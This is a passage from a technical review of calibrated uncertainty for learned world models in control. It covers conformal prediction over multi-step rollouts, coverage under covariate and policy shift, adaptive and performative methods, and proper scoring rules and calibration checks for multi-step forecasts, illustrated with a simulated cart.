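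Prajapat and colleagues compared the method with sequential ellipsoids on a simulated car changing lanes. The ellipsoids became too large to compute beyond 14 steps. The sampled functions produced sets for all 51 steps, about three seconds of driving. With enough functions, these sets stayed within the track. The experiment used between 200 and 20 million functions. Its conditions were favourable, with almost no noise and a Lipschitz constant of 1.0016 in a specially chosen norm.

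On a simulated pendulum, 70 functions were enough for a safety level of 99.9%, but each controller update took about 105 ms, longer than the pendulum's 15 ms time step. In both tests, φ came from counting random draws. The theorem also requires a known B, bounded noise and a Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics, not just for the model. A deep ensemble can also hold its functions fixed by having each network complete its own rollout, but no theorem ensures that one of five networks is within ε of the true dynamics.

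### Calibrating on the long-run distribution

One-step sets can also lose coverage because the distribution of states changes during a run. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on an invariant measure, a distribution of states that the dynamics leave unchanged. If the first state of a run follows this distribution, every later state does too.

Their theorem assumes that the calibration states and the starting state are independent draws from the invariant measure, and that the calibration data played no part in training. Each one-step set then has coverage of at least 1 − α at any fixed step of the run. Combining this with the Lipschitz tube gives

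Pr(e_j ≤ r(L^j − 1)/(L − 1) for all j = 1, …, k) ≥ 1 − kα.

The engineer does not have to choose k before calibrating, but the guaranteed coverage falls with every step and, for α = 0.025, reaches zero at 40 steps.

The test system was a point rotating around a circle, with a third variable that received a kick of size 3 on 2.2% of steps. The model was linear and could not represent the kicks. Calibration on independent draws from the invariant measure gave the intended one-step coverage of 97.5%. With consecutive states from a single run, coverage averaged 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across repetitions. Calibration on a short run that started outside the usual region gave 81.5%.

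Over five steps, the tube contained 89.1% of paths, just above the guaranteed 87.5%, with an average radius of 0.39. Calibrating the largest error in each run gave 97.5% coverage with a radius of 3.0. This comparison favours the tube because the two methods had different targets. About 11% of five-step runs contain a kick, and the tube could miss all of these and still meet its guarantee. The other method had a target of 97.5%, so its sets had to be large enough to include kicks. With a target of 87.5%, its sets could have left them out too.

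Independent draws from the invariant measure are hard to obtain for a real machine. The experiment approximated them by running a long simulation and discarding its beginning. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues leave open how approximation errors affect coverage. They also note that a new feedback policy can change the invariant measure and invalidate the calibration.

### Horizons that grow with the data

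In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) calibrate on one long record and let the horizon H grow with the record's length. They divide the squared error at each step of a forecast by the recent average squared error for that step, then average over the H steps to get a single score. The threshold is a quantile of past scores, weighted toward times when conditions resembled the present. The sets can therefore widen when the cart approaches a rough stretch.

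The theorem assumes a strictly stationary process whose dependence on the past fades quickly enough. The distribution of scores must also vary smoothly with the d variables that describe current conditions. The coverage of the whole path then differs from 1 − α by at most a constant times

n^{−ζ/(2ζ+d)} + √((M + W + 2H)/n),

where n is the number of available scores, ζ ≤ 1 measures the smoothness, W is the number of recent observations used to fit the forecaster, and M is the number of past errors in each average. Coverage approaches its target as long as H, M and W all grow more slowly than n. A bound of the same order holds under almost any given current conditions, with a constant that depends on them. He and Yang also prove that no method can achieve a better rate for all scores that span the same number of observations.

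The bound does not give an engineer a usable number. For n = 10,000, ζ = 1, d = 2, M = W = 100 and H = 20, the expression is about 0.25 before it is multiplied by a constant that depends on unknown properties of the process. The theorem also does not represent actions separately, so it applies to a world model only under a fixed policy.

The experiments compared the new method with separate thresholds combined by a union bound, at a target coverage of 90%. In one simulation where the noise depended on current conditions, both methods covered about 90% of three-step paths overall, but in the noisiest quarter of conditions the new method covered 89.6% and the union bound 82.4%. On hourly output from a Texas wind farm, the new method covered 90.4% of ten-step paths with smaller sets than the union bound, which covered 97.8%. In simulations with independent noise, the union bound covered between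 90.2% and 90.6%, which fits the earlier calculation that it overshoots the target only slightly unless errors carry over from step to step.

The new method did less well in a simulation with nonlinear dynamics and changing volatility. At one end of the range of conditions, it covered only 84.9% of three-step paths. A few of its sets were enormous because they relied on a handful of similar past cases, one of which had an extreme error.

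The shape of the sets can also be a problem for a planner. The score limits the average squared error along the path, so a path can stay in the set even if almost all of its error is at one step. Relative to its usual error, that step can be √H times as far from the forecast as it could be if the error were spread evenly, or about 4.5 times as far for H = 20. A planner that checks each step for collisions has to allow for this larger error.

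## Coverage when the data shift or the policy changes

A new policy can reduce the coverage of a conformal set even if the world model and the real system stay the same, because errors measured on the old policy's states and actions no longer represent the errors under the new policy. On the cart's track, the constant ±38 mm interval has 90% coverage when the cart splits its time equally between the smooth and rough stretches. The interval covers only 80% of steps on the rough stretch, so a policy that spends 90% of its time there reduces overall coverage to 82%.

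An engineer who knows how the inputs have changed can reweight the old errors. Otherwise, they can try to bound the loss of coverage or adjust the sets as new outcomes arrive. All of this becomes harder when the planner uses the sets to choose its actions, because the sets then influence the data they have to cover.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for a change in inputs when the transition kernel stays the same. Each state and action gets the weight

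w(s, a) = p_new(s, a) / p_old(s, a),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities (or densities) of that input under the old and new policies. In the example, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on the smooth stretch and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on the rough one. Let w₁, …, w_n be the weights of the calibration transitions and w the weight of the new state and action. The ith calibration error receives probability

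w_i / (w₁ + … + w_n + w).

The remaining probability, w / (w₁ + … + w_n + w), goes to an infinite error, which stands in for the unknown error of the new transition. The threshold q̂ is the smallest value with at least 1 − α of the probability at or below it. If all the weights are equal, q̂ is the ordinary split conformal threshold. For the policy that favours the rough stretch, the interval grows from ±38 mm to ±48 mm, which restores 90% coverage overall.

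The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we know all n + 1 transitions but not which is the new one. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under the shift, the probability that a particular transition is the new one is proportional to its weight. The new error is therefore a random draw from the weighted errors, so it lies at or below their 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change these probabilities, so the ratio needs to be right only up to a constant.

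The set is infinite whenever the new transition's share of the total weight exceeds α. With 99 calibration transitions whose weights add up to 99, a 90% set is infinite if the new transition's weight is above 11, meaning that its state and action are more than 11 times as common under the new policy as under the old one. If the old policy never visits that state and action, the weight is infinite and more data from the old policy will not help.

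Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable, because a few transitions dominate it. A rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

For 1,000 transitions split equally between the two stretches, this gives 610. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with an artificial shift in two of the five inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weighted intervals, about as much as with ordinary conformal intervals calibrated on only n_eff points.

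### Weights for a new policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply this method to world models. When only the policy changes, the weight is a product of two ratios:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)].

The state occupancy d(s) is how often a policy visits state s, and π(a | s) is its probability of picking action a there. Suppose that in some state the old policy pushes hard on 10% of visits and gently on the rest, while the new policy pushes hard on 50%. The action ratio, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, is then 5 for the hard push and 0.56 for the gentle one.

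The action ratio is easy to compute if both policies are known and the old one picks its actions partly at random. If the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, the log contains no examples of any other action there. The occupancy ratio is harder to compute because it depends on how the real system responds. It equals 1 for the first action if both policies start from the same distribution of states, but after that it has to be estimated.

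One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an input probability h of being new, the estimated weight is h/(1 − h). In the airfoil test, weights from two kinds of classifier gave 91.0% coverage. The classifier can be trained on inputs alone, without their outcomes. For a robot, however, the states that a new policy visits depend on its earlier actions, so the engineer must either run the new policy first or simulate it with the world model, whose errors then affect the weights.

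Weighting whole runs reduces the effective sample size much more. The previous section calibrated on the largest error in each run, and transferring that score to a new policy requires the ratio for the entire run, which is the product of the action ratios at every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two pushes with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The ratio at each step is 1.6 or 0.4, and the average squared ratio under the old policy is 1.36. After one step, the effective sample size is still about 74% of n. After 20 steps, it is about n/1.36²⁰, or about 21 for 10,000 runs. After 50 steps, an effective sample size of one requires almost five million runs.

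### A test on robot data

Mittal and Gupta tested one-step weights on DINO-WM, a published world model for a Franka robot arm, which they kept frozen. DINO-WM predicts the features that DINOv2, a pretrained image network, would extract from the next camera frame. They used 192 transitions from 15 real episodes of picking, pushing and folding. The nonconformity score was the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual features.

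Mittal and Gupta created a shift by resampling the 192 transitions. They ranked the transitions by the size of the commanded movement, with a rank g that runs from −1 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The probability of drawing a transition was proportional to exp(−λg) under the old distribution and exp(λg) under the new one, so a larger λ means a stronger shift from small movements to large ones. Large movements were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.80 between rank and score. For each λ, they drew 500 calibration transitions from the old distribution and 10,000 test transitions from the new one, and repeated this 50 times.

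The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% sets. The shift is measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

| λ | Total variation distance | Ordinary | Exact weights | Learned weights | Learned, capped at 5 | Effective sample size (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
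| 0.5 | 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary sets covered only 55.0% of outcomes, while learned weights restored coverage to 90.9%. The weighted sets were larger because the average threshold rose from 0.94 to 1.28, not far below the largest score in the whole pool, 1.46.

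Engineers often cap large weights to stabilize the result. Here a cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. Any set of estimated weights is exactly right for some new distribution, though perhaps not the intended one. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between that distribution and the intended one. This distance was 0.009 for the learned weights, and the cap raised it to 0.187.

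An engineer cannot calculate this distance without the true weights. Mittal and Gupta also give a bound based on how much the classifier's average loss exceeds the lowest possible average loss. Held-out data can help to put an upper limit on this excess. Under the strongest shift, this bound guaranteed only 66.5% coverage.

The experiment tested learned weights under favourable conditions. The classifier was a logistic regression that received only g, and the logarithm of the true ratio was exactly linear in g. A real change of policy could alter the camera images, the objects and the position of the arm in ways that no single variable describes. The calibration and test samples also came from the same 192 transitions, so the test included no new transitions. No second policy controlled the arm. Both the experiment and the theory cover only single steps, and the theory also assumes that the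 physical dynamics do not change.

### Unknown drift

The dynamics themselves may change, for example as the cart's motor wears out, and the engineer may not know how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage in this case. The engineer chooses a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration transition without looking at the data, usually with larger weights for recent transitions. The new transition has a weight of 1. Let Z be the sequence of all n + 1 transitions, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the ith and the new one swapped. Coverage is then at least

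1 − α − Σ w_i TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ w_i),

where TV is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing and there is no loss, whatever the weights. If the transitions are independent, TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the ith transition and the new one.

Suppose the transitions are independent and the distribution k steps ago differs from the current one by at most 0.001k. With equal weights on the last 1,000 transitions, coverage could fall by up to 67 percentage points. If the weights instead shrink by 5% with each step back, coverage falls by at most about 4 points, so a 90% set still has at least about 86% coverage. However, this weighting reduces the effective sample size to only 39.

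Consecutive steps of a single run are not independent. Swapping two distant steps would make the cart jump along the track, so TV(Z, Zⁱ) could be close to 1. However, Barber and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for sequences of errors instead of transitions. This can make the bound much tighter, because errors at different positions may be similar.

These distances are unknown in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without the densities and proposes an alternative that uses unlabelled data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, which is often much smaller. In one example from that paper, the total variation bound is useless, but the new bound leads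 to an interval with 90% coverage in large samples. Both approaches still need some information about how the new data differ from the old.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this requirement by adjusting the sets after every outcome. At step t, the method builds a set with a nominal miss rate of α_t instead of α. It then observes the true outcome and sets err_t to 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The update is

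α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

If α_t falls below 0, the method outputs a set that contains everything, so the next step cannot be a miss and α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and the next step must be a miss. As a result, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

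|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the policy or the dynamics change at every step, but it can take a long time to become useful. With a step size of 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.905/5 = 0.181, so the miss rate could be as high as 28%. The bound reaches 0.01 only after 18,100 steps, or half an hour of driving. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound at 1,000 steps to 0.019, but three misses in a row then take α_t from 0.1 to below 0, which makes the set infinite.

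The guarantee concerns only the overall share of misses, so the misses can all come at the worst time. Suppose 900 easy steps pass without a miss. With γ = 0.005, α_t rises to 0.55, so the cart enters a difficult stretch with sets calibrated for 45% coverage. Even if the next 100 steps are all misses, the overall miss rate is exactly 10%. Hajihashemi and Shen (2024) recall in *Multi-model Ensemble Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Environments* that a method that outputs every possible outcome 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise achieves the right coverage but is useless.

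Coverage can hold up better on real data than in these examples. Gibbs and Candès predicted stock volatility, and their method kept coverage close to 90% over two-year windows for all 12 stocks they tested. A version with fixed α failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Much of the later work deals with choosing the step size. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also by Gibbs and Candès, runs several step sizes in parallel and adapts to the size of the shift without knowing it in advance. Its performance bound applies to time intervals of one chosen length. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) extended such bounds to intervals of every length by starting new copies of the method at different times and retiring old ones. Hajihashemi and Shen also let each copy choose among several prediction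 models, since the best model may change with the data. In their classification experiments, this produced smaller sets with coverage near the target. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) argues that most existing methods still adapt slowly.

All of these methods need to observe what happened, so they cannot correct an imagined rollout. A planner that compares 1,000 possible 20-step plans generates 20,000 predictions, but it executes only one action before planning again and so observes only one new outcome. The error of a 20-step prediction becomes known two seconds later, and only if the cart follows the plan. If the cart is about to drive onto ice for the first time, the sets will widen only after outcomes start to fall outside them.

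*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive conformal inference to monitor a world model while a robot operates. The model predicts a latent state, and an encoder infers the actual latent state from the next camera image. The distance between the two is the nonconformity score. The method places a ball around the next prediction and uses the worst latent state in the ball to judge whether an action is safe. The ball's radius cannot exceed a cap that comes from earlier calibration runs.

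Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps at which the true latent state lies outside the ball. For a run of 100 steps with the settings from their simulations, this share is at most 47% with probability at least 95%. The theorem requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that exchangeability can fail once the safety system starts to override actions, and they describe their method as reactive, with no formal safety guarantee.

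### When the sets influence the policy

A planner that uses uncertainty sets will usually prefer actions with small sets, and some sets are small only by chance. Suppose the cart can take ten equally difficult routes, and an engineer calibrates a 90% set for each from nine errors. Each set has 90% coverage on average. If the planner always takes the route with the smallest set, average coverage on the chosen route is 73%, even though neither the model nor the real system has changed. The kernel theorems avoid this problem because their bands hold at all inputs simultaneously.

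Weighted conformal prediction in its original form does not solve this problem either. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, where the new distribution is fixed in advance, from feedback covariate shift, where it depends on the calibration data. Special weights exist for feedback over one or several rounds. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that ratios calculated separately for each sample correct for the difference between two policies but ignore the dependence on calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that such ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. Its method tunes the ratio between the new and old policies directly, so it does not have to estimate the ratio afterwards.

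The feedback is stronger if other agents react to the robot. A car that predicts a pedestrian will stay within a small region drives closer, and the pedestrian then moves differently. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) handles this by repeatedly planning, collecting new data and recalibrating, and it analyses when this process converges.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, also provide a guarantee for each round before the process settles. Let r be the radius that the current plan uses and q the radius that new data show to be sufficient under that plan. Switching immediately to q would change the plan and could make q too small. The new radius r′ must therefore satisfy

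r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the other agents' paths can change when the radius changes. For r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.5, the smallest valid choice is 1.33 m. If the data instead require an increase from 1 m to 2 m, the new radius must be 3 m, because the larger radius changes the plan again. The formula requires κ < 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, recalibrating without the correction reduced coverage of the pedestrian's path to almost zero in the early rounds. With the correction, coverage stayed at its 90% target while the radius shrank. A second simulation, with six drones, used κ = 0.6, which is outside the range of the convergence proof, but the radius still settled at about 1 m. Coverage did not collapse in this simulation even without the correction, probably because the drones had learned to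 avoid one another and reacted little to changes in the plan. The guarantee depends on knowing a safe starting radius and a limit on how strongly the other agents react. This limit plays a similar role to the norm bound B in the kernel theorems and can be just as hard to obtain.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves limits for the more general case where the data distribution depends on the deployed predictor. Its guarantee applies at equilibrium, when retraining on the resulting data no longer changes the predictor. The total variation distance between two predictors' data distributions is at most the sensitivity L times the distance between the predictors. If L ≥ 1, no method with finite data can guarantee coverage in every such environment unless it sometimes outputs the set of all possible outcomes.

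If L < 1, coverage is possible but requires more data. Suppose the average outcome is a + Lθ when the predictor outputs θ. The prediction equals the average outcome at θ = a/(1 − L), so an error in estimating a grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). The data needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor, so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. These are worst-case results, and L depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. There is no standard way to determine L for a robot.

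Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that retraining and calibration can be separate steps. If the engineer freezes a predictor that is within ε of equilibrium and then calibrates it on newly collected data, coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Lε.

Fresh data can also test a planner that uses its own sets. The engineer fixes the radius, lets the planner use it, and records whether each new run stays inside its sets. If 29 independent runs all stay inside, the engineer can be 95% confident that trajectory coverage is at least 90%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. This test needs no weights or sensitivity constants, but it applies only to that radius, planner and set of operating conditions. If a run leaves its sets and the engineer chooses a larger radius, the planner will behave differently, so the test has to start again, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated attempts.

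## How multi-step probabilistic forecasts are scored

The coverage theorems depend on assumptions that a real system may violate, so developers also test a world model's forecasts against recorded runs. A multi-step forecast is usually a collection of sampled rollouts that represents a probability distribution over the system's whole path. Scoring rules rate the distribution with a single number, while calibration checks compare its probabilities with observed frequencies. Both can miss errors that affect planning, especially incorrect dependence between steps and failures in rare states.

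### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. It is proper if, for every true distribution G and every forecast F,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y), where the outcome Y follows G.

On average, no forecast then beats the truth. A strictly proper rule has the true distribution as its only minimum.

Suppose the cart has a 30% chance of hitting the wall and a model predicts a chance of q. The Brier score is (q − y)², where y is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

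0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²,

which is lowest at the honest answer, q = 0.3. The absolute error |q − y| looks just as reasonable, but its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 0, so a developer who tunes a model on it will end up with one that predicts no risk of a crash.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same problem in real forecasts. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure from a five-member weather ensemble and multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by a factor r. Four proper scores were best when r was between 1.62 and 2.41, because the ensemble was overconfident. Two improper scores were best when r was 0.05 and 0.02, which left the forecasts with almost no uncertainty. Meteorologists had used one of these improper scores to assess ensembles.

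### Scores for one variable

The log score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the observed value. In training, probabilistic ensembles minimise the log score of a normal distribution. Extreme errors can dominate the total. In the slipping-wheels example, the true velocity was nine standard deviations from the prediction. The squared-error term for such a step is about 40, compared with an average of 0.5 for a calibrated step, so it would make up almost half of that term's sum over 100 steps if the other 99 were calibrated. The log score also needs a density, which has to be estimated when the forecast is a finite set of rollouts.

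The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works directly with samples:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which a single-point forecast would always do best. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single point. It is also the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t", added up over all thresholds t.

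The two scores treat overconfidence differently. The table shows three forecasts for the smooth stretch of the track, where the true standard deviation is 10 mm.

| Predicted standard deviation | Coverage of 90% interval | Log score above the minimum | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 59% | 0.81 | 6.1 mm |
| 10 mm | 90% | 0 | 5.6 mm |
| 20 mm | 99.9% | 0.32 | 6.6 mm |

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that CRPS favors overconfident forecasts over cautious ones: for a distribution of any shape, dividing the true scale by some factor always gives a better expected CRPS than multiplying by it. The log score has the opposite tendency for normal distributions. A developer who picks the model with the lowest CRPS may therefore pick one whose uncertainty sets are too small, even though CRPS is a proper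 score.

Scores for small ensembles need a correction because the usual estimate of the second term averages over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, which understates the spread. As a result, the expected CRPS of a perfect five-member ensemble is 20% too high. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) uses "fair" versions of the scores, which remove this bias.

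### Scores for whole rollouts

Suppose the cart's predicted position has a standard deviation of 10 cm at both step 10 and step 11. If the two errors are nearly equal, the sampled paths are smooth. If the errors are independent, they jump by about 11 cm on average in a tenth of a second, on top of the expected motion. The CRPS at each step is the same in both cases.

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors:

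ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. It is strictly proper. To assess dependence between steps, the vector must contain the whole rollout, as in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026). *FaCoDiff* (2026) instead calculates the score separately at each step, which captures dependence between variables but not between steps. Variables with different units also need rescaling, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate.

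Even when computed over the whole rollout, the energy score is only weakly sensitive to errors in predicted dependence. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) studied normal forecasts with the correct mean and variance for every component. If two components are perfectly correlated and the forecast treats them as independent, the expected score is only 7.4% worse than the best possible. This penalty stays below 15% for any number of components. By comparison, shifting a perfectly correlated forecast by one standard deviation makes the score 48% worse. Predicting a correlation of 0.4 when the truth is 0.8, a more realistic error, makes it less than 2% worse.

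Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score for this reason in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. It compares the differences between components:

VS(F, y) = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of components and the weights w_ij can emphasise pairs that are close in time. In the example, it penalises a forecast with 11 cm jumps if the real path is smooth. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, found in simulations that p = 0.5 worked better than the energy score and two other variogram scores. But the variogram score is not strictly proper. If a model places the cart one metre too far to the right at every step, all the differences are still correct and so is the score.

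### How often the scores detect an error

A proper score ranks the true distribution first only on average, so a short test can easily miss a bad forecast. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They created 19 kinds of error and set the size of each so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 test cases, with a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows how often other scores detected four of these errors, averaged over different numbers of variables.

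| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | 83% | 10% |
| All variances too small | 45% | 61% | 78% |
| Correlations missing | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| One of the distribution's peaks missing | 9% | 10% | 8% |

A score that ignored the forecast would reach 5%. The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match the log score at detecting missing correlations. The six datasets that Marcotte and colleagues found in common use had between 5 and 57 test cases.

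They also trained a model on data from solar power plants, treated it as the truth, and introduced three errors into its forecasts. Removing all correlations cost a simulated plant operator 2.3% of profit. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, but the CRPS did no better than chance. Adding a constant to every forecast cost 5.1% of profit. The CRPS always detected this, while the energy score did so 19% of the time and the variogram score only 5%. All three scores usually detected the remaining error, a 5% overestimate of every value. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using several scores, each aimed at a feature that matters for the application. For a cart near a wall, one such feature is the smallest distance to the wall during the rollout. Applying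 the CRPS to this number tests the joint forecast of all steps.

### Calibration checks

The probability integral transform (PIT) is u = F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its histogram is flat. For an ensemble, the rank histogram replaces u with the number of members below the outcome. In either histogram, a U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased. In a perfect five-member ensemble, the six possible ranks are equally likely, so the outcome still falls outside the ensemble's range a third of the time.

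Several other checks reduce calibration to one or two numbers:

- **Expected calibration error.** One version for regression takes the predicted 10%, 20%, …, 90% quantiles, finds the share of outcomes below each, and averages the absolute gaps between these shares and the stated levels. *FaCoDiff* instead counts the outcomes in ten intervals that should each hold 10% and averages the gaps. For the first section's model with standard deviations ten times too small, whose 90% intervals have only 13% coverage, the two versions give 0.20 and 0.14. Values from different versions are therefore not comparable.
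- **Coverage at one and two standard deviations.** For normal forecasts, these should be 68% and 95%. If the model uses one standard deviation, 22 mm, for both the smooth and rough stretches of the track, they are 76% and 93%. Too many outcomes lie close to the prediction and too many lie far away, which is typical of a model that averages over different conditions.
- **Ratio of error to spread.** This is the root-mean-square error divided by the root of the average predicted variance. It should be about 1, or 1.10 for the mean of a perfect five-member ensemble. For a world model, the predicted variance must include the noise as well as the disagreement between networks.

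In Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts, the ratio was 3.30/2.13 = 1.55. Multiplying the standard deviations by 1.55 would still have left the intervals too narrow, since 50% intervals needed a factor of 1.78 and 90% intervals needed 2.11. The ratio also doesn't reflect where the errors occur. It is exactly 1 for the model that uses a spread of 22 mm everywhere, although that spread is too large on the smooth stretch and too small on the rough one.

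### Sharpness and set size

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed with simulated forecasters in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, the outcome followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changed from round to round. The ideal forecaster knew the mean. The "climatological" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the right distribution with one shifted up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster chose at random between forecasts that were too high, too low or too wide.

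| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters had nearly flat PIT histograms, so the histograms did not show which forecaster was best. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, subject to calibration. For prediction sets, this means reporting their size along with their coverage.

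A smaller set can be worse than a larger one with the same coverage. The interval score for a 1 − α interval is its width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it, so lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery used it to compare three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 simulated forecasts, all with coverage within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79 but shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Intervals from the true conditional distribution were wider on average, at 4.00, but scored 9.55 against 10.64 for the narrowest kind. A planner that used the narrowest intervals would get no warning in the most uncertain situations.

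### From single steps to whole trajectories

Suppose a model's sets have exactly 90% coverage at each of 20 steps. The share of runs that stay inside all 20 sets depends on how the misses fall:

| Pattern of misses | Trajectory coverage |
|---|---|
| All in the same 10% of runs | 90% |
| After a miss, the next step misses half the time | 30% |
| Independent | 12% |
| Exactly two in every run | 0% |

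If misses are independent across steps, 90% coverage at each of 20 steps gives a trajectory coverage of 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. Per-step coverage is the same in every row, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether 90% of rollouts are safe to rely on or none are. Testing trajectory coverage requires counting how many complete runs stay inside their uncertainty sets at every step.

### Counting independent evidence

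A single run of 1,000 steps contains 981 overlapping windows of 20 steps, but neighbouring windows share 19 of their steps, so one bad skid can put 20 windows outside their sets. Gneiting and colleagues note that even for ideal forecasts k steps ahead, PIT values up to k − 1 steps apart can be dependent. Keeping only 50 non-overlapping windows reduces the dependence but does not remove it, since all 50 come from the same cart with the same load and battery.

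Suppose 20 separate runs of 50 steps give a per-step coverage of 90%. If all 1,000 steps were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.9 percentage points. If misses in the same run have a correlation of 0.2, the data are only as informative as about 93 independent steps, and the margin is 6.1 points. To estimate the margin without knowing the correlation, the developer can draw 20 whole runs at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

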